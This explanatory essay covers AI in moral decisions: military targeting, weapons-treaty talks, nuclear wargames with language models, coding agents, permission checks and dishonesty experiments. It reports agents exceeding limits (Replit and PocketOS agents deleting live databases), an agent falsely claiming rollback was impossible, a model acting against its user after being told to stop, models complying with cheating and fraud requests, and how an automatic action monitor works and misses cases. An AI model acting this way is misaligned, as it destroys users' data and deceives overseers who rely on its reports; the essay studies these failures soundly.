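- Early in the war, commanders allowed strikes on junior militants that they expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians.

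The army denied the central claim. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that analysts independently check that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders assess proportionality separately for each strike.

The established facts are that the database exists and that the army used it in its intelligence work. The claims about the scores, the 20 seconds, the error rate and the permitted deaths come from anonymous officers, and the army disputes them. The Guardian also found a recording of a talk from 2023, before the war, in which the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence described using machine learning to find Hamas members who resembled known ones. He said that people made the decisions. The talk makes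 it more likely that such a tool existed, but it doesn't show how officers used Lavender in Gaza.

Both accounts include a human in the process, but they differ on what that person did. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. If the reported 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there. An officer who checked only that the people listed were men would catch very few of these errors. The army has not published any records of how long each review took or how often analysts rejected a name, which would do much to settle the dispute.

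The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike concerns proportionality, and a more accurate system would not have fixed that problem. Even if all ten of ten targets had been militants, ten strikes at the lower limit could have killed 150 civilians. Setting a fixed allowance for a whole class of targets also means judging proportionality in advance, when the law requires a commander to judge it for each attack. If the officers' account is right, people made that moral judgment, and the system's speed let them apply it thousands of times.

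### What the rules require

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" may mean that a person approves each shot, or that an officer decides where and when to switch the weapon on. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot in its automatic mode fits this description fairly well.

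When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding between the United States and China includes no means of verification, and it covers only the final decision, which was not Petrov's to make. A government could give his job to a machine and still abide by this understanding, but its leader would then decide on the basis of a warning that no person had questioned. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review was a little broader, because it also kept a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president.

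Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. The parties wanted quite different things:

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within a year |
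| A clear majority of states | A mandate to negotiate binding rules |
| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | No negotiations, since existing law already covers these weapons |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The meeting ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

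Jurist reports that government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Russia is right that distinction and proportionality already apply to an officer who uses an autonomous weapon. But those rules don't specify how much the officer must know about each target, or how long a weapon may search before someone checks on it. The time spent reviewing each target, reported as 20 seconds in the case of Lavender, is a good example of what a treaty could regulate and existing law mostly leaves open.

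### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued about a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI model Claude by contract. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

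Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for defence. He objected that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together to improve their reliability.

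The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. WFMD quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" anyway. Officials also worried that a model with built-in limits might stop working in the middle of an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats as undisputed Anthropic's account of a meeting on 24 February, at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them.

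Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, under two different laws. The courts have since disagreed about whether he could:

- **27 August 2026.** Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the usage limits were purely contractual, since the company could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude.
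- **25 September 2026.** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that, even without an off switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States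 Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

Much of this dispute is about Moor's distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide. Anthropic's argument about weapons concerns ability, which testing could in principle assess, while the Pentagon's concerns power. A government can reasonably insist that elected leaders, not a supplier, set the limits on its weapons, and a supplier can reasonably decline to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. A limit set by contract is also easy to avoid, because the Pentagon can buy from companies that do not ask for one.

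### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now well behind the best models, played 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

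The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

| | Nuclear threats or displays | Use of battlefield nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The study's most cited figure, 95%, is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays, not the share in which either side used a nuclear weapon. Still, Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely". None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of their choices.

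GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every one of those games against the other models. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. But the model's restraint without a deadline did not predict how it would act with one.

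In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign on the last turn and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". By Moor's test of justification, that description sounds like the words of someone who takes distinction and proportionality seriously, even though it was used to justify nuclear strikes.

The game included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, counts 46 of these accidents and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. The objection is fair for the last column, because accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. But accidents affected only about 7% of roughly 650 actions, so they can't explain why nuclear use was so common or why no model ever made a concession.

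Another objection is that wargames are meant to reveal how people think under pressure, so a game without people misses the purpose. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) attributes this point to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who criticised Payne's study in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026). The objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what governments would do, but a weaker reason to ignore the results when deciding whether to take a model's advice, because that decision depends on the model's own tendencies.

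The results may also depend heavily on the scenario. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed neighbours. The AI players at first avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson enough that they raised the stakes. Payne's study also had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but those models are older still.

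Payne is concerned about language models that analyse a crisis and suggest options, a use that defence ministries are already exploring. Nobody has proposed letting a language model launch nuclear weapons itself, and a leader who chose from its list of options would keep control of the decision in the sense that Biden and Xi affirmed. But if the model behaved as these did, the list would contain no concessions, and the leader would have to notice that they were missing.

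## AI agents: who should approve each action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, change files, use online services and send messages. Its choices therefore have real effects, unlike those of a language model launching missiles in a wargame. If someone asks an agent to fix a fault in a website, it issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, often dozens of times, until it finishes or asks a question.

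A permission prompt shows the user an AI agent's next command and pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the cautious default for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was to ask before every file change and operating system command, which put a human in the loop at every step.

### The Replit accident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

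The freeze failed because nothing enforced it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin as complaining that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and as saying that the agent broke another one seconds after he posted that complaint. The agent also reported that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone, but the rollback worked. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer.

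Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes requires the agent to understand why the records matter to anyone.

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem while working on a test version of the software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and left some rental firms with no record of customers who had come to collect a car. The agent later produced a confession, but that is not evidence that it understood what the loss meant.

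PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that a person who deleted the same storage on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

AI agents can also destroy the work of people who aren't programmers. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes when he had Claude renumber some pages. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a television show's production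 server reportedly erased months of work, and the show could not air.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

A permission prompt can prevent a deletion only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

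The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. This automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
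| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check caught nearly everything the testers caught. The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands it let through. Having these testers review the commands that passed the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue, or the loss of vigilance that affected Uber's driver, could explain that fall. It does not explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command after seeing few prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

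That assumption makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to people working on their own projects, for whom the true figure could be higher or lower. They know which database holds their customers' records and will suffer if it disappears, so they may read more carefully. But people tend to take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and a developer in the middle of a familiar project may have already clicked through thousands of prompts.

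The choice of commands probably made the check look more reliable, because many real mistakes are not clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that engineers tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

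Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves people's own projects, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. If people prefer to approve actions themselves when the work is risky, their sessions would contain more harm even if auto mode's check were no better than they are at catching it. The comparison also relies on an AI model to grade the sessions.

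### Judging plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people should judge aims and plans while machines check the steps. Plans are easier to read than commands and need approval less often. They also concern what the user wants, which an automatic check is less able to measure.

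The two percentages support this idea less than they seem to. Most single commands are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user might also reject only 3% of them. And many people who reject a plan probably prefer another approach rather than having spotted a danger. Researchers could test whether people spot dangers in plans by hiding a dangerous step in one and counting how many people notice it.

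A plan also cannot cover problems that nobody has encountered. PocketOS's agent was working on a test version of the software, and most sensible people would have approved that plan. The agent decided to delete something later, when it hit the login problem. People who approve only plans therefore need a reliable check on each step, and the agent should come back to them when the plan stops working.

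Experienced users seem to supervise agents more loosely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and intervening when necessary.

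That may be partly right, but not every interruption is a safety check. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent also gives little protection against a fast mistake. Someone watching PocketOS's agent would have had nine seconds to understand what it was doing and stop it.

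Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason for the drop is that long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve one by one. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the real shares are probably lower.

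Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If users had to approve only those, they would see about eight prompts per 1,000 actions and might actually read them.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company profits when its agents work longer without stopping, but its later experiment supports the conclusion. Anthropic also reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off. For those users, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is no check.

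### How the automatic check sorts actions

In auto mode, some actions go ahead without reaching the check. Reading and searching cannot change anything. Edits inside the project's own folder can do damage, but developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Most other actions go to the check, which has more than 20 rules about what to block. The examples that Anthropic gives fall roughly under four questions:

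| Question | Usually allowed | Usually blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Editing a file in the project | Overwriting the project's stored history |
| Does it destroy or weaken anything? | Installing software that the project already lists | Deleting large amounts of cloud storage, or switching off security logs |
| Does it stay inside the user's own systems? | Saving code to the session's own working copy | Posting an internal script on an outside website |
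| Did the user ask for it? | Deleting something the user named | Deleting shared copies of the code after a vague request to "clean up old branches" |

The last question requires the most interpretation. The check treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to change anything. The engineers also withhold the agent's own explanations from the check, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action. The check did worse when they included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. This is a practical problem for Moor's idea of judging a decision maker by its justifications.

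When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user must again approve actions manually, which is a form of deferral. In one case inside Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from carrying out deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

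Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were answering one prompt after another. An engineer who reviews a single planned change to a payment system can look up what each command does and make sure there is a backup. The engineer may also know something that isn't available to the check, for example that a database labelled "old" is still used for payroll. The check also misses one dangerous command in nine, which is too many when a single command could ruin the business.

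The programmer Simon Willison agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that its agents resist hostile instructions hidden in material they read. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The PocketOS accident supports his view, because the key the agent found gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, far more than the work required.

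### When an imperfect agent is worth using

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also includes access as one of three factors in a mathematical model of delegation. People often delegate to someone whose goals differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. In this model, whether delegating makes sense depends on the agent's accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), its alignment (how closely its values match those of the person delegating) and its reach (which actions it has access to).

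An invented example shows how the three interact. Suppose a programmer repairs 70% of faults correctly, an agent repairs 95%, and a correct repair is worth $100. The agent puts less value on tidy code than the programmer does, so each of its repairs leaves a mess that costs $20 to clear up. The average value of a repair is then:

programmer: 0.70 × $100 = $70

agent: 0.95 × $100 − $20 = $75

The agent is the better choice even though it does not fully share the programmer's values. Suppose it also has access to the live database, and that once in 1,000 repairs it deletes data worth $50,000. That costs $50 per repair on average, so the agent's value falls to $25 and the programmer should do the work. If a backup reduces the loss to $500, the average cost is 50 cents, the agent's value is $74.50, and it is again the better choice. The agent's skill and values are the same in each case, but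 the better choice changes with the agent's access and the cost of undoing its mistakes.

An agent's ability to take more actions can also be a reason to delegate to it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can open two extra boxes that contain only gains, so Alice does better on average by letting him choose.

It is much harder to justify delegating every possible decision. Even when a person and an agent share the same values, the person should do so only if she totally trusts the agent's estimates. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect that too:

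*E*(*X* | the agent's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every *X* and *t*

If a person and an AI agent may differ in values as well as beliefs, Herrmann and colleagues prove that broad delegation requires the agent to share every preference between options that the person would have once she knew its beliefs and values. Otherwise, at least one of the delegated decisions will depend on exactly the point where they disagree. The proof assumes that the agent has consistent beliefs and goals, which language models often lack. Inconsistency would presumably make such broad delegation even harder to justify.

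A coding agent may have a narrow task but still be able to take a very wide range of actions, because it works on a general-purpose computer. PocketOS wanted help with a test version of its software, but it had in effect also given the agent access to its live database.

High accuracy on the task is also not enough if the agent is wrong about where it is working. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, during security tests, some of its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real after testers told them they were in a simulation. Unlike the testers in the prompt study, these models did not have good reason to think that nothing was at stake.

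*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how much freedom to give an agent on a task. The amount depends on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how far success is a matter of taste. If a program can check a mathematical proof, people need little trust in whoever produced it. An agent that can delete a database needs strict limits. An agent designing a logo needs a person to say what they like, probably several times.

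The framework also borrows two ideas from research on human organisations. One is the span of control, the number of workers a manager can supervise properly. For AI, this means the number of agents a person can oversee without getting too tired to notice mistakes. Nobody has yet established that number. The other is the zone of indifference, the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. When agents pass work down a chain, a small misunderstanding can spread the whole way because each agent treats its instructions as acceptable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context.

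Clarifying questions would help with vague instructions such as "clean up old branches", but each one takes more of the user's attention. If agents ask too often, people may start answering as automatically as they approve permission prompts.

A fully autonomous agent would also have to make moral decisions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people may never choose to allow this, because current agents are so poor at making such decisions. But reserving moral decisions for people is difficult when an agent takes hundreds of small steps, any of which might involve one. For example, whether to delete an old file may depend on whether a colleague still needs it.

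## Moral choices handed to language models: what experiments show

The coding agents did damage that nobody had asked for, but an agent can also do harm by carrying out a dishonest request. Human assistants sometimes refuse such requests. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines refuse too, and whether people ask machines to do things they would not do themselves. More than 8,000 people took part in the 13 experiments, according to a summary with the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work.

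### Cheating at dice

Each participant saw ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported the results, and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

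| Who reported | What the participant did | Stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose data from an honest player, an occasional cheat or someone who always reported six | about half |
| A machine with a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

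With explicit rules, someone who wants the machine to report a die roll of two as a six has to tell it to. With the dial, the same person can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. They assigned people to the methods at random, so the difference didn't arise because dishonest people chose the vaguest method. In another experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, and they were honest at almost the same rates as when people had to delegate.

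The dial did encourage cheating, though some of the people counted as cheats wanted only a little extra profit. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, which is about the rate the researchers observed. But random settings would have put only a sixth of the cheats at full profit, and between a third and a half of them chose it. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

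Businesses often set goals like this. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing program that its maker advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Department of Justice accused the company of unlawful price-fixing. A landlord could use such a program without asking anyone to fix a price.

### Who refuses

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to other participants, who could earn a bonus by following them. The researchers also ran a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, so declaring too little took money from a charity.

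| Fully dishonest requests carried out | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. There was no reliable difference in the dice game and a small one in the tax game, where people wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a human agent to declare 85%. Human agents and GPT-4 differed more in how often they complied. Out of 100 requests to cheat fully at dice, human agents would carry out 42 and GPT-4 would carry out 93, so delegating to GPT-4 could increase cheating even if people became no less honest.

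Some of the human agents may have refused for reasons other than conscience, such as worry about their standing on the recruitment site. Their refusals still stopped more than half of the attempts, and delegating to GPT-4 removed most of that protection. Market pressure could make this worse. When participants in a further study chose an agent by its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

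The researchers also tried to make four models refuse. When given no warning, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests to cheat fully at dice, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. (GPT-4's figure differs from the one in the table because it comes from a different sample of instructions.) A general reminder about fairness and integrity got GPT-4 to report honestly most of the time, but the other three mostly kept cheating unless the researchers added an explicit ban to the end of the user's message: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." In the tax game, milder warnings in the same place also worked well, except on Llama.

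Such a specific ban is hard to use as a general safeguard because the service's operator has to predict each kind of cheating. The human agents who refused did so without a list of forbidden kinds of cheating.

### What newer models do

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same experiments with the strongest models of 2026. The most similar tests on newer models give mixed results.

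Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writes that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model to delete the employee's messages. Across ten runs per model, 12 models obeyed at least half the time. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

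This study used a single scenario with heavy pressure to obey and had no human agents for comparison, but it included two models that Köbis and colleagues also tested. Llama 3.3 obeyed most of the time in both studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never covered up the violent crime, yet it almost always cheated at dice. A developer who had tested it only on serious crimes would have misjudged how it handled petty cheating.

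Dishonest requests also tend to be less blunt than the chief executive's. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. Marcus asks it to tell 11 investors that they will share $180,000, a figure the company's lawyer has not approved. When an investor asks why the sum is so low, Marcus asks for a short, friendly reply. He then has GPT-5.5 remove an "outdated" spreadsheet line that shows $35,000 going to his own account. GPT-5.5 does all of this, and refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the board minutes so that they seem to approve the payment.

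Marcus never asks for help with a fraud, just as people who set the dial to "maximize profit" never ask for a lie. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 went to the opposite extreme, passing Marcus's records to the lawyer and then, after he had told it to stop, warning the investors. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so their examples don't show how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use. They do show that the same model can help with a fraud in one run and recognise it in another.

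### Testing moral competence without an answer key

A researcher can compare a reported die roll with the real one, but most moral questions allow no such check, and their standards are, in Moor's terms, fuzzy. Even so, in *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies and found that researchers had mainly tested whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared cases.

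Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a different approach in *Nature* in 2026, separating moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, or producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people rely on it, for example to allocate organs for transplant. One of the researchers, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the approach to UAB Reporter (2026).

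A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Its training data include the standard dilemmas and much of what philosophers have written about them, so it may give a good answer by doing little more than repeating that material. The researchers therefore want new cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. In one of their cases, artificial insemination makes a man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. A model that relied on the resemblance might condemn this as incest, even though no relatives had sex with each other.

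Testers can also change one detail of a case and see whether the model's answer changes. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test needs both kinds of change, because a model that labeled every lie wrong would pass the weekday test but fail the party test.

Some models' moral choices change with details that have nothing to do with morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which one a model preferred. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences did not hold up.

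Moral differences between cultures make models harder to test, because a model that departs from one society's view may be following another's. The *Nature* paper suggests a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. People within a society also disagree, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments with theirs on real dilemmas. The models matched people's judgments where most people agreed, but drew on a narrower range of values than people did where opinion was divided. This makes the models less useful as advisers, since people rarely need advice when everyone agrees on what is right.

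### Evidence for and against

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a column in the *New York Times*. This shows that the model can write advice people respect, but persuasive but mistaken advice could get the same ratings. May objects that calling this "moral expertise" assumes an ability nobody has properly tested.

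In the same year, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found biases that a reader of any single answer would probably miss. The models they tested were more strongly biased than people towards doing nothing. Most also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. If a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake, the model may say no. If she asks instead whether she should keep quiet about it, the model may say no again. The two answers give opposite advice, though each could come with a good argument. The bias probably came from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, so developers might be able to remove it.

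Several results from 2026 are more favourable. For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover, and the best models' answers met only about 60–70% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. When they asked models to write the lists too, three leading models captured 84–89% of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be.

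The objection is good, but the new test may be too easy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86%, slightly more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to write an analysis, and so decide what deserved attention, Llama scored 54% and Gemini 72%. Listing everything that might matter doesn't require judging what matters most, as making a decision does. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would capture.

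*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests models without needing correct answers. The researchers asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, then added irrelevant material and asked again. Lazar, one of the researchers, reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that capable models identified much the same features both times. But a model that overlooked the same important feature both times would also do well on this test. Spotting the right features does not guarantee a stable verdict either. Zhu and Lazar cite another 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

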